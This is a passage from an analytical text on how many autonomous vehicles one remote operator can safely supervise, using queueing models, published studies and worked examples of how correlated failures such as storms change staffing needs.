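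Understanding the scene, or gaining situation awareness, means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, list factors that make this harder for remote operators, including ambiguous situations, a limited view, poor interfaces and network delay. They adapted the list from methods for estimating human error in industries such as nuclear power, and do not measure how many seconds each factor adds. Network delay probably adds the least, since the longest one-way delay in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is May Mobility's, at 500 milliseconds.

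Correa-Jullian and colleagues also expect the difficulty of switching between tasks to depend heavily on how many vehicles each operator has. If so, adding vehicles would make requests more frequent and each one slower to handle, and fan-out would overestimate how many vehicles one operator can handle. Interaction time barely changed with team size in Crandall and Cummings's experiment, but their robots all did the same job in the same maze. Switching from a taxi at a flooded underpass to a truck at a police checkpoint might take longer than switching between those robots.

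The time needed to act depends on what the operator can ask the vehicle to do. Tesla's operators can unlock a door, reboot a system, change the destination or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If they have to drive the car themselves as a last resort, 100 metres at the 10 mph limit takes 22 seconds, on top of the time already spent on whatever did not work. This escalation produces a few very long requests among many short ones.

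Interaction time also depends on the interface. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide automated vehicles past road works using three interfaces, one for planning a path, one for guiding the trajectory and one for setting waypoints. An interaction time measured with one of these may not hold for another, even at the same road works.

The time an assistant spends checking can depend on traffic. Waymo's letter describes a vehicle that delayed taking a route its assistant had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the vehicle backed up to make room, and the assistant proposed that it merge back onto the road. The time between the two suggestions depended partly on the cyclist. If the assistant had returned to the pool right after the first suggestion, they would have been free sooner, but another assistant might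 then have had to work out the scene again.

After handling a request, an operator who was halfway through a report or watching other vehicles needs time to recall where the work stood or find out what has changed. An idle agent in a pool has no work to resume and so needs no such time. The delay affects the interrupted work, so the vehicle that caused the interruption may have driven off before the operator has fully recovered.

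Company logs may not cover all seven parts. Aurora starts recording a session when the specialist opens the remote assistance software, according to Interiano, so the time spent noticing the request and turning to it may be missing. Motional evaluates its agents partly on the time they need to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. Neither company published these times. When a person steps in without a request, it is also unclear when the interaction starts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* handles this problem, for drivers who intervened on their own initiative, by measuring backwards from the moment the automation disengaged.

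### Why a planned intervention can be shorter

Nickerson and Skiena give the example of cars that drive themselves through a city except at roundabouts, where a remote operator takes over. The operator can see on a map when a car will reach the next roundabout. They assume that the operator's attention must start to build shortly before the car enters, so that the operator understands the scene when taking control.

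An operator who knows in advance when and where a vehicle will need help can skip most of the noticing, and can do part of the understanding and deciding before the vehicle needs help. The operator can also finish a step of other work first, which makes that work easier to resume. For these reasons, the time for the blocked road in the table drops from 160 seconds to 90. Acting and checking take as long as before because the vehicle still has to get past the same obstacle.

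The saving is smaller if the operator's preparation time is included. Suppose the operator spends 60 seconds studying the roadworks before the vehicle arrives. The vehicle gets through sooner, but the operator has spent 150 seconds on it in total, only ten fewer than without a plan. The operator saves more if several vehicles use the same preparation. If five trucks pass the roadworks that afternoon and the scene stays the same, the preparation adds 12 seconds per truck, for a total of 102 seconds each.

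A planned intervention can still go wrong if the scene changes after the operator looks at it. For example, a delivery van may park across the only way round, and the operator then has to work out the scene again under time pressure. Planning therefore makes the usual request shorter and its start more predictable, but some requests will still take a long time.

### Measured times and their limits

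*Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003), a study published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that human interventions took an average of 161 seconds. This is the best-known early figure for remote driving. Nickerson and Skiena cite it and calculate that if one operator had four cars and each intervention took that long, the last car would go unmonitored for over eight minutes while the operator dealt with the other three.

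Nickerson and Skiena warn against generalising from one study, and note that Scholtz and colleagues thought better interfaces might shorten the time. The figure is also 23 years old and comes from rough ground, where there are no lanes or traffic lights to help the operator interpret a scene, so it is useful mainly as history. Their eight minutes is also based on an average. The last car would be left alone for much less time if all three interventions were short, and could be left alone for much longer if one were very long.

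Terrain may matter too. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) compared arid with wooded ground in a follow-up field study, *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*. They counted the interventions of each type and separately analysed how long operators needed to gain situation awareness. Separating these measures makes sense for road vehicles too, because a new city could make requests more frequent, harder to understand, or both.

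Waymo's agents give advice, while the off-road operators intervened in the driving, so the difference between 161 seconds and the few seconds of a typical Waymo request does not measure progress.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested what makes interventions go worse. Thirty-two people, some ship navigators and others video gamers, supervised simulated autonomous ships. The researchers varied the number of ships each participant supervised (one or three), the time spent watching passively before the intervention (5 or 30 minutes), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether the participant had a decision support system. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had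 to detect the event and take over.

Participants performed worse when they monitored three ships instead of one, when they had little time, and when they had no decision support system. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall. Dividing attention or switching between ships could explain the result for three ships, but the experiment measured performance, not how long each part of an intervention took. The result applies most directly to operators who monitor several vehicles. An agent in a pool, who deals with one vehicle and ignores the rest, may not have the same difficulty.

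The finding on monitoring time needs more caution. Thirty minutes is short compared with the 12-hour shifts of Aurora's specialists or the 7.5 hours that Tesla's operators typically spend in their seats. The study was also small. Its five factors, at two levels each, gave 32 combinations with one participant for each, so each comparison was probably between two groups of 16. The handover always came first, so participants had more practice by the time of the takeover, which makes it hard to tell whether detecting the event themselves made the task harder.

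A mean interaction time of 25 seconds doesn't show how many requests would fit into the 20-second or the 60-second window. If every request took 25 seconds, none would fit into the shorter window and all would fit into the longer one. In the invented fleet, 90% of requests would fit into either window and 10% into neither, so lengthening the window from 20 seconds to 60 would make no difference.

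Researchers have recently begun to study remote driving on public roads, but there is still little data on how long it takes. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the vehicle intervened because of the remote driver's performance. With experience, remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. Two operators may therefore handle the same vehicle at the same junction differently, so the distribution of interaction times probably depends on who is on shift as well as on what goes wrong. The 183 cases do not show how long remote driving takes when it goes well, because they include only occasions when the safety driver intervened.

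The distribution also changes as the software improves. In 2022, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions, according to its letter. By March 2026 their share had fallen to about 6%, after the software got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. An interaction time that Motional measured in 2022 would therefore reflect a different mix of problems from the one its agents handle now.

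Motional doesn't reveal whether those obstacles were quick or slow to deal with, but the difference affects operators' workload. Suppose the software in the invented fleet learns to handle half of the confirmations alone. Out of every 100 requests, 45 disappear, all of them short. The mean interaction time rises from 25 seconds to 37, and the total work falls by only 18%. Waymo's software is sending fewer requests per mile, and if most of the requests that disappear are short, its agents' workload will fall more slowly than the request count.

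## How many vehicles are safe when failures are independent

In the running example, vehicles drive for 30 minutes on average and then need two minutes of help, which gives a fan-out of 16. That figure assumes evenly spaced requests. Independent failures occur at irregular intervals, so sometimes several vehicles need help at once and all but one have to wait. The safe number of vehicles depends on how often this happens and how long a vehicle can wait without danger.

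### Tolerable wait and safe fan-out

The tolerable wait is the longest time that can pass between the request and an operator turning to the vehicle without causing danger or unacceptable obstruction. A stopped vehicle usually stays put while the operator works on it, so a company has to allow for the working time as well. If a car can stand in a bus lane for four minutes before the obstruction becomes unacceptable, and an operator needs two minutes to get it moving, its tolerable wait is two minutes.

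A long wait can cause problems even when the vehicle itself is in no danger. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with failed automated vehicles. In many of them, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the driving system by hand when they had more important work to do.

Safe fan-out is the largest number of vehicles per operator that keeps the chance of a request exceeding its tolerable wait below a set limit. Someone has to choose that limit because it can't be calculated. The examples below use a tolerable wait of two minutes and a limit of 5%. Both values are illustrative and don't come from any regulation.

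### Why full use leaves no slack

An operator cannot save idle time for later. If no request comes between noon and 12:06, those six minutes go unused, and the three requests that would have filled them on a perfect timetable arrive later, in addition to the others. An operator who is normally idle half the time soon catches up, but one with sixteen vehicles never does, because they already generate enough work to fill every minute.

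If requests kept coming at the same average rate however many vehicles were waiting, this operator's queue would tend to grow without limit. But the fleet is fixed and a stopped vehicle sends no new requests, so the queue levels off once enough vehicles are waiting to slow requests to a rate the operator can handle.

### A queue with a fixed number of vehicles

Suppose one operator has N vehicles and helps them in the order in which they ask. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source queue because the requests come from a fixed number of vehicles. Neglect times average 30 minutes and interaction times average two minutes. Both are exponentially distributed, so the chance that one ends in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. For example, an interaction that began a minute ago will last another two minutes on average.

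Let P(n) be the share of time during which n vehicles need help, including the one the operator is helping. When n − 1 vehicles need help, the other N − n + 1 are driving, and together they send (N − n + 1)/30 requests a minute. A busy operator completes half a request a minute. In the long run, the number needing help must rise from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back, so

P(n − 1) × (N − n + 1)/30 = P(n) × 1/2

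P(n) = P(n − 1) × (N − n + 1)/15

To find how long a vehicle waits, the calculation needs the state of the queue at the moment the vehicle sends its request. A standard result is that the vehicle finds the others as they would be if they were the whole fleet. With three vehicles, the one that asks for help therefore finds the other two as they would be in a fleet of two. Setting N = 2 gives

P(1) = P(0) × 2/15

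P(2) = P(1) × 1/15 = P(0) × 2/225

The three shares must add up to one, so P(0) is 225/257, P(1) is 30/257 and P(2) is 2/257. The requesting vehicle has an 87.5% chance of finding the operator free, an 11.7% chance of finding one vehicle ahead of it and a 0.8% chance of finding two. One exponential interaction with a mean of two minutes lasts longer than two minutes 36.8% of the time, and two in a row do so 73.6% of the time. The chance of waiting more than two minutes is therefore

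11.7% × 36.8% + 0.8% × 73.6% = 4.9%

The same steps give the figures for larger fleets.

| Vehicles | Share of time operator is busy | Requests that find the operator busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 12% | 16 seconds | 4.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 25 seconds | 7.7% |
| 8 | 48% | 42% | 77 seconds | 22% |
| 16 | 86% | 82% | 5 minutes 25 seconds | 65% |

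If at most 5% of requests may wait too long, the safe fan-out is 3, although the formula gives 16. With eight vehicles, the operator is idle more than half the time, but more than a fifth of requests still wait too long. With sixteen, only about 13 vehicles are driving at a typical moment.

Even three vehicles may be too many for some purposes. Together they send about 5.6 requests an hour, and one of those requests waits too long roughly every 3.7 hours, or twice in a working day. If the limit on requests that wait too long were 1% instead of 5%, the operator could supervise only one vehicle.

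The tolerable wait matters just as much. At the 5% limit, the safe fan-out is 2 if vehicles can wait 30 seconds, 3 if they can wait two minutes and 11 if they can wait ten minutes. A company might therefore more than triple the safe number by getting its vehicles to stop on wide shoulders instead of in traffic lanes, even if its software failed just as often and its operators worked no faster.

### When the assumptions fail

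The calculation assumes that the vehicles fail independently. A storm or a power cut violates that assumption, and the waits can then be far longer than those in the table.

It also assumes that the average neglect time stays the same all day. If neglect time falls to 15 minutes in the rush hour, 9.5% of requests from a three-vehicle fleet wait too long. A company that averages over the whole day would miss this because the quiet hours would offset the busy ones, so the rush-hour figure is the one to plan for.

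As long as interaction times are exponential and the vehicles are independent, neglect times affect the long-run waits only through their average, so they don't need to be exponential. Vehicles that nearly always drive for about 30 minutes cause the same waits as vehicles that sometimes drive for two minutes and sometimes for two hours, if both average 30 minutes.

Operators may also slow down under load, but the calculation assumes a constant pace. In their road-works experiment, Colley and colleagues found that requests went unattended for longest, and operators differed most from one another, when operators had four requests at once. Some of the delay came from requests queuing, so the result doesn't prove that each interaction took longer. But if load lengthened the average interaction from two minutes to two and a half, 7.3% of requests in a three-vehicle fleet would wait too long. A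 fleet size that is safe for an average operator may also be unsafe for a slow one.

In the model, a vehicle stands still until it gets help, but Waymo's vehicles often keep driving after they request help and resolve the question themselves before an agent replies. If the request then drops out of the queue, it takes none of the operator's time and shortens the wait for the requests behind it. A vehicle that keeps driving can also run into a second problem before anyone has dealt with the first, which the model doesn't allow for.

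The model's operator takes requests in order of arrival. Moving a vehicle on rail tracks to the front of the queue shortens its wait but makes the others wait longer, which is worthwhile if the others are on wide shoulders. This requires a person or software to judge urgency correctly. Crandall and Cummings estimated how often people in their maze experiment chose the right robot to help next, and found that they chose less well as the robot team grew. It therefore seems risky to rely on a busy operator to identify the urgent cases.

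### What variable interaction times cost

Exponential interaction times are a convenient assumption, but real ones may vary more. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for any mix of interaction times, provided that one operator serves requests in order and that they arrive at random at a constant average rate:

mean wait = λ × (mean² + variance) / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of requests per second, the mean and variance are those of the interaction time, and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. The formula assumes that λ stays constant however many vehicles are waiting, so it suits a large fleet whose vehicles each send few requests but overstates the wait for a small fleet.

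In the invented fleet from the previous section, with its 10-second confirmations and 160-second blocked roads, request durations have a mean of 25 seconds and a variance of 2,025, so mean² + variance is 625 + 2,025 = 2,650. If every request took exactly 25 seconds, the variance would be zero and the sum would be 625. At the same request rate, the mean wait is therefore about 4.2 times as long (2,650/625) with the mixture as with constant durations.

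| Operator busy | Requests per hour | Mean wait, all 25 seconds | Mean wait, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 12.5 seconds | 53 seconds |
| 80% | 115 | 50 seconds | 212 seconds |

The operator's average workload is the same in both columns. With constant durations, a vehicle that finds the operator busy waits an average of 12.5 seconds for the current 25-second interaction to end. With the mixture, the current interaction is usually a blocked-road request, and the average time left is 53 seconds, more than twice the length of the average request.

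Shortening the longest requests therefore helps most. If the operator could resolve blocked-road requests in 90 seconds instead of 160, the mean wait at 72 requests an hour would fall from 53 seconds to 14. Part of that drop would come from the operator being busy 36% of the time instead of 50%.

A mean wait does not determine a safe fan-out, because it doesn't show how many requests exceed their tolerable wait. At 72 requests an hour, the mean wait in the mixture is 53 seconds, but half of the requests are answered immediately and the rest wait about 106 seconds on average.

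### The 161-second cascade

In the example from Nickerson and Skiena, the last of four cars gets no attention for 3 × 161 = 483 seconds, or just over eight minutes, while the operator deals with the other three. How often this happens depends on why the cars need help. If cars drove for 30 minutes on average between independent failures, and intervention times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 161 seconds, only about one request in 300 would come while all three other cars were already waiting or being helped. But the cars in their scenario enter the same dangerous stretch of road one after another, so a calculation that assumed independence would badly underestimate how often their requests overlap.

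The operator they described also monitors the cars, so even a car with no problem goes unwatched for those eight minutes. To avoid this, they proposed that one supervisor watch many vehicles and hand each one that needs help to the next available operator. They compared this to a call centre, where a group can handle bursts of calls that would overwhelm one person.

### Why pools help

A vehicle served by a pool of operators waits only if all of them are busy, and it waits for less time because any of them may be the next to finish. If ten operators are all busy with interactions that average two minutes, one becomes free every 12 seconds on average.

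In the example with 30 minutes of driving and two minutes of help, suppose two operators have three vehicles each. As calculated above, 4.9% of requests wait more than two minutes. If the operators share all six vehicles, only 0.6% do. Sharing could instead let them take on more vehicles. The table shows the largest fleet that each pool can serve with no more than 5% of requests waiting over two minutes.

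| Operators in pool | Vehicles | Vehicles per operator | Share of time operators are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 19% |
| 2 | 13 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 55 | 11 | 68% |
| 10 | 134 | 13.4 | 83% |

Pooling ten operators raises the safe fan-out from 3 to more than 13 vehicles per operator, with the same vehicles and skills. This closes most of the gap to the formula's 16, because the operators' busy and quiet spells largely cancel out when vehicles fail independently.

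The table assumes that anyone in the pool can take any request. Waymo's certificates divide its pool into smaller, overlapping ones, which loses some of the benefit of pooling. Pooled operators may also need longer to understand each vehicle. If that raised the average interaction from two minutes to two and a half, the 134 vehicles would create enough work for 10.3 operators, and the pool of ten could not keep up. The lone operator with three vehicles would still be idle most of the time. A large pool run close to capacity can handle chance overlaps between requests, but it has little slack when every request takes longer than expected.

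### Requests that cannot wait

Some requests cannot wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studies automated vehicles that merge onto a motorway under the control of a remote supervisor. The supervisor has to take over a few seconds before a possible collision. If nobody is free at that moment, the vehicle merges unsupervised.

They assumed that merges need supervision at random and independently at each slip road, and that all supervisors form one pool. Let a be the average number of merges that would be under supervision at once if there were always enough supervisors. With k supervisors, the fraction of merges that get none is

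(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

A company picks the largest fraction of unsupervised merges it will accept and finds the smallest k that meets that limit. Suppose it accepts one unsupervised merge in a thousand, and each merge takes 30 seconds. At 120 merges an hour, a is 1 and the company needs six supervisors. At 1,200 merges an hour, a is 10 and it needs 21, only three and a half times as many supervisors for ten times the work. The six supervisors are busy about a sixth of the time, and the 21 are busy nearly half the time.

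Hickert and colleagues also found that cooperation between automated vehicles on the motorway helps more than adding supervisors. If the vehicles share their planned movements and make room for one another, far fewer merges need a supervisor. In their model, the number of supervisors per automated vehicle then falls as more vehicles on the road become automated.

Pooling operators helps less when one vehicle occupies several of them. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a system in which a vehicle that predicts trouble sends its data in advance. Software generates several possible versions of the next few seconds, and a different operator advises on each, so the vehicle has a response ready for whichever version occurs. Each request is therefore a batch of tasks. If batches contain ten tasks and twenty operators are on duty, two vehicles occupy every operator and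 a third has to wait, even though the vehicles failed independently.

When requests arrive in batches, a company also has to decide what counts as a prompt answer. Daw and colleagues separate the chance that at least one task in a batch starts at once from the chance that all of them do. The two chances are the same for single requests. The researchers still found remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car, but they warn that batches strongly affect waiting times.

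### Remote drivers for Dutch trucks

Formulas like these apply only when requests arrive at random, but trucks leave when their deliveries are due. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated a day of freight in the Dutch province of South Holland, using a model calibrated on truck diaries. It assumed that 1% of the tours, about 1,240, used remote driving. A remote driver drove each truck for the whole of every trip and could take another truck while the first was loading or unloading.

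The researchers varied the number of remote drivers per truck from 0.3 to 1 and the time needed to take over a truck from zero to three minutes. Remote drivers had to rest for 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving, or take shorter breaks between trips. If no remote driver was free, trucks that needed one waited in a single queue.

The average tour lasted 7.37 hours, and the truck was moving for 3.71 of them. By the fan-out formula, one remote driver could handle about two trucks, or 0.5 drivers per truck. In the simulation, 0.6 drivers per truck was always enough to avoid delays. At 0.5, with nine-hour shifts, trucks waited between 4 and 10 minutes on average and completed more than 90% of tours in the usual time. The formula works much better here than in the example with sixteen vehicles, mainly because the remote drivers worked as a large pool.

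Results worsened quickly below that ratio. With 0.3 remote drivers per truck, a three-minute takeover and a nine-hour shift starting at 5 a.m., trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average, and the day's tours took 86% longer to finish than with a driver in every cab. The takeover time made much less difference than the number of remote drivers per truck, which makes sense because a typical trip lasts nearly an hour.

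When the centre ran for 24 hours, however, 250 remote drivers served 800 trucks, and average waits were only 4 to 12 minutes. The ratio was again about 0.3, but it included every truck that drove at some point in the day. Because the tours were spread over more hours, a smaller share of the trucks needed a driver at the same time. A ratio of operators to vehicles therefore means little unless the reader knows when the vehicles are in use.

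The simulated trucks waited at loading docks, where a delay costs money but seldom endangers anyone, so none of these ratios is a safe fan-out for vehicles that fail on the road. Madadi and colleagues did not settle how long a wait is acceptable for a truck.

Having more vehicles per person can also reduce interaction time. The University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* describes a queueing model of a taxi service whose remote drivers can drive any car in the fleet. A service with more cars than drivers could match or improve on the usual quality of service. Idle cars parked around the city are closer to the next customer, so a remote driver probably spends less time on each pick-up.

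### Staffing estimates for whole countries

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) calculates the largest operator pool to date, one that covers all driving in the United States. It uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to estimate how often a caller will find every agent busy. The calculation assumes that requests are random and independent and that all operators are in one pool.

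Goodall assumed that every vehicle was automated, which put 25.3 million on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift. Nobody had published how often vehicles request help, so Goodall used disengagements, which occur when test drivers or the software switch off automated driving. Waymo's 2018 rate worked out to one disengagement every 397 hours. The total staff includes both shifts and people on their days off.

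| Average time between requests | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes per request | 10 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 10 hours | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1,444,296 |
| 397 hours | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 100,000 hours | 36 | 112 | 198 |

Goodall wanted a vehicle to have to wait for an operator no more often than an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, which is about once in 4.3 million hours. If a vehicle requests help every 397 hours, fewer than one request in 10,000 can wait at all.

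A pool this large needs little spare capacity to meet this target. If requests take five minutes, handling them would occupy about 18,050 people, counting shifts and days off. Goodall's estimate of 19,072 is only 6% higher. Tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion added just 6.3% to the staff. Small pools need proportionally more spare capacity. With one-minute requests every 100,000 hours, the work would occupy about 14 people, but the estimate is 36.

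The request rate is the weak assumption in this estimate. With one five-minute request every 397 hours, the fan-out formula gives 4,765 vehicles per operator, more than a hundred times the 43 per agent that Waymo's public figures imply for 2026. Goodall acknowledged that disengagements differ from requests, and Waymo's vehicles send many requests when they could continue without help. At one five-minute request an hour, the country would need 7.2 million remote operators, more than the 4.4 million people it employed as drivers. Because the true request rate is not public, the table is best used to convert a given rate into a staff size.

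In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) made a similar estimate for separate metropolitan areas. They assumed that a tenth of vehicles were driverless, with one disengagement every 11,000 miles, and that each disengagement required ten minutes of help. New York would need 103 remote drivers at peak times and Phoenix would need 43. New York has three times as much driving as Phoenix but would need only 2.4 times the staff, again because a larger pool needs proportionally less spare capacity. Hampshire and colleagues point out that rival companies with separate centres would need more people in total than one shared system.

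Goodall also tested a sudden surge, in which an attack on a city put another million automated vehicles on the road at the busiest hour. On the night shift, no operator would be free for 57% of requests, but the average wait would be 8 seconds. In Goodall's formula, that average includes requests answered immediately, so the vehicles that did queue would wait about 14 seconds on average. On the day shift, 16% of requests would queue and the average wait would be under a second.

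These short waits depend on the assumption that the attack puts more vehicles on the road without making any of them more likely to fail, so each extra vehicle still requests help only once in 397 hours. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency order that stops vehicles from driving themselves, and 147,000 of them request a remote driver at the same time. That is nearly eight times Goodall's national staff of 19,072, many of whom would be off duty.

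## How correlated failures lower the safe number

A city-wide lockdown is an extreme example of a common-cause event, which makes several vehicles need help. Storms, power cuts and network faults are more familiar examples. These events produce correlated failures, which occur together more often than they would if each vehicle failed independently. The safe fan-out of 3 in the running example assumed independent failures, so that while one vehicle needed help, the others would mostly still be driving.

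The case for a lower number has three premises:

1. An operator can resolve only a few requests at once, and often only one.
2. Requests cannot wait indefinitely.
3. Shared causes make several vehicles send requests at about the same time.

If all three are true, some requests in a large enough burst will wait too long, even if the operator was idle beforehand. Safe fan-out then depends on both the average load and the largest burst a company can credibly expect.

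The argument still holds if one operator can help more than one vehicle at once. In the road-works experiment, Colley and colleagues concluded that one person could deal with several parallel requests "within certain limits", though their participants were alert and rested. They thought these limits depended mainly on how long vehicles can be neglected and how many missed requests are acceptable or could be passed to other operators. An operator who could handle two vehicles at once would still leave six waiting if eight requested help at the same time.

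In *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020) simulated a regional road dispatch centre that also handled automated vehicles. They assumed that a call for remote control could wait one minute and would then take 20 minutes on average, while a call from a passenger could wait seven minutes. These figures are guesses, because no public data existed. If they are roughly right, one dispatcher could not handle two simultaneous calls for remote control in time.

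Shared causes can also defeat backups. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe recalls the Air France flight that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice clogged all three of its speed sensors. The extra sensors protected against one breaking, but not against weather that affected all three. Remote operation has a similar weakness, because two mobile networks may share towers, machine rooms or bundles of fibre, so a single fault can cut off both (*AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator*, a 2022 blog post).

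Vehicles can share bad information too. Cummings and colleagues describe how navigation apps sent drivers towards closed roads during the Thomas Fire in Southern California because the apps detected little traffic on them. A fleet that relied on the same data could make the same mistake in every vehicle.

One request can also lead to another. If a taxi stops in a narrow street, the taxi behind it may soon need help to get round it. Daw and colleagues note that queueing theorists use a Hawkes process, in which each arrival makes another more likely for a while, for such chains, and a Cox process for outside shocks such as storms. A storm in a city can have both effects, first stopping some vehicles directly and then leaving others stuck behind them.

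### How a storm changes the estimate

When a storm crosses a city, rain and spray obscure cameras and other sensors. Flooded streets and fallen trees close roads that are still open on the vehicles' maps. Traffic lights go dark where the power fails, and mobile networks slow or drop out. A vehicle might cope with any one of these problems, but in a storm it and the vehicles around it may face several at once.

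The storm shortens neglect time because vehicles encounter more situations they can't handle. It lengthens interaction time because the images are poor, the map is out of date, and the usual detour may also be flooded. It also shortens the tolerable wait, because the water may be rising or a fire engine may need the lane.

The input data in Cummings and colleagues' simulation are one indication of how much longer interactions can take in an emergency. Dispatchers at the centre sometimes have to ask mapping companies to correct their apps. In 2018, for example, dispatchers in North Carolina had to get apps to direct people away from the coast as a hurricane approached. The simulation allowed two to three minutes for this task on a normal day and 25 to 120 minutes in an emergency. A remote assistant does different work but could be slowed for the same reason if a route depends on information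 from other organisations.

The storm values in this table are invented to show how the three changes combine.

| | Ordinary day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Interaction time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tolerable wait | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Fan-out | 16 | 3 |
| Requests that wait too long, with two vehicles | 2.3% | 27% |
| Safe fan-out at the 5% limit | 3 | 1 |

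With two vehicles, the shorter neglect time alone would raise the share of late requests from 2.3% to 6.1%. The longer interaction time alone would raise it to 9.6%, and the shorter tolerable wait alone to 3.8%. Together they raise it to 27%, an increase about twice the sum of the three separate ones. A company that tested its staffing against each change separately would underestimate the share of late requests during the storm. The table is still based on the assumption that vehicles fail independently during the storm, only more often, so it leaves out requests that arrive in the same minute.

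A network failure can delay the burst of requests. Vehicles that lose contact cannot send them, so the operators may be idle while vehicles are stranded in the street. When the network returns, all those vehicles may send requests at once.

### Eight vehicles and one shared event

Suppose one operator supervises eight vehicles in ordinary conditions, with a neglect time of 30 minutes and two minutes per request, and that 5% of each vehicle's requests come from events that affect all eight. Each vehicle sends one request per 30 minutes of neglected operation, so it sends one of these shared requests every 600 minutes, or ten hours.

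Even if the operator is idle when such an event occurs, only the first vehicle gets help immediately. The second waits two minutes on average, the third waits four, and the eighth waits 14. On average, six of the eight wait longer than two minutes.

Adding these events to the queue equations from the previous section barely changes the operator's workload, but it makes long waits more common.

| Eight vehicles | All failures independent | 5% of requests from shared events |
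|---|---|---|
| Share of time operator is busy | 48% | 48% |
| Requests that wait over 2 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| Requests that wait over 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Time when all eight need help | 4 minutes a year | 31 hours a year |

The last row assumes round-the-clock service. A company that tracked only how busy its operators were would see no difference between these two fleets.

Shared events also lower the number of vehicles one operator can safely supervise. With three vehicles, they raise the share of requests that wait over two minutes from 4.9% to 6.5%. This exceeds the 5% limit, so the safe number falls from 3 to 2. If vehicles can wait ten minutes, the safe number falls from 11 to 9.

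These drops look modest because the limit counts every late request equally. Six late requests spread over a day may each block a different street for a few minutes. Six from one storm may block the same district at once, when ambulances need to get through. A company could therefore set a separate limit for bursts. If an event hits all of an operator's vehicles, the last one waits for all the others, so its average wait stays within the tolerable wait, TW, only if

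number of vehicles ≤ 1 + TW / IT

This is the fan-out formula with tolerable wait in place of neglect time. It gives 2 vehicles for a tolerable wait of two minutes and 6 for ten minutes. Because the formula leaves out neglect time, making vehicles fail less often does not raise the limit. The formula is lenient because it uses averages, which about half of all bursts may exceed. But it also assumes that an event hits every vehicle, which is strict because few events do. If an event hits only half of them, the limit doubles.

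### Correlation in a larger fleet

Real events rarely hit all vehicles or none. To describe partial overlap, let each of N vehicles need help with probability p at a given moment, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, the vehicles are independent, and if r is 1, they always need help together. The average number needing help is Np, whatever the correlation. The variance of that number is

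variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent vehicles, since each contributes p(1 − p). Each vehicle also forms a pair with N − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds r times p(1 − p). As the fleet grows, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of vehicles, so a small correlation can have a large effect on the variance.

In the running example, a vehicle needs help 6.25% of the time if an operator is always free. With 100 vehicles, an average of 6.25 need help at once. The standard deviation of that number is 2.4 if the vehicles are independent, but 5.9 if the correlation between them is 0.05.

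A correlation of 0.05 would be easy to miss when comparing vehicles two at a time. If one vehicle needs help, the chance that another particular vehicle also does is 10.9% instead of 6.25%. Yet the spread for the whole fleet is almost two and a half times as large as it would be without the correlation.

As shown in the previous section, large pools need proportionally less spare capacity because busy and quiet spells cancel out. The next table shows the standard deviation of the number of vehicles needing help, as a percentage of the average.

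| Vehicles | Average needing help | Independent | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25 | 39% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 12% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 625 | 4% | 87% |

The percentage keeps shrinking as a fleet of independent vehicles grows, but it levels off at about 87% when the vehicles are correlated, because adding vehicles that react to the same weather does not average out its effect.

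A company can't work out how large its worst bursts will be from the average and the correlation alone. Consider two fleets of 100 vehicles for which both figures are about the same. The first is in a city where blackouts leave all 100 vehicles needing help 0.33% of the time. Otherwise, each vehicle needs help independently with a probability of 5.9%. The second is in a city where it rains 10% of the time. Each vehicle needs help with a probability of 22.5% in rain and 4.4% in dry weather.

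Both fleets average 6.25 vehicles needing help at a time, with a correlation of 0.05, but they need different staffing. In the blackout city, all 100 vehicles need help at the same time for about 29 hours a year, while in the rainy city more than 50 almost never do. However, more than 15 vehicles need help at the same time almost a tenth of the time in the rainy city, compared with less than half a percent of the time in the blackout city.

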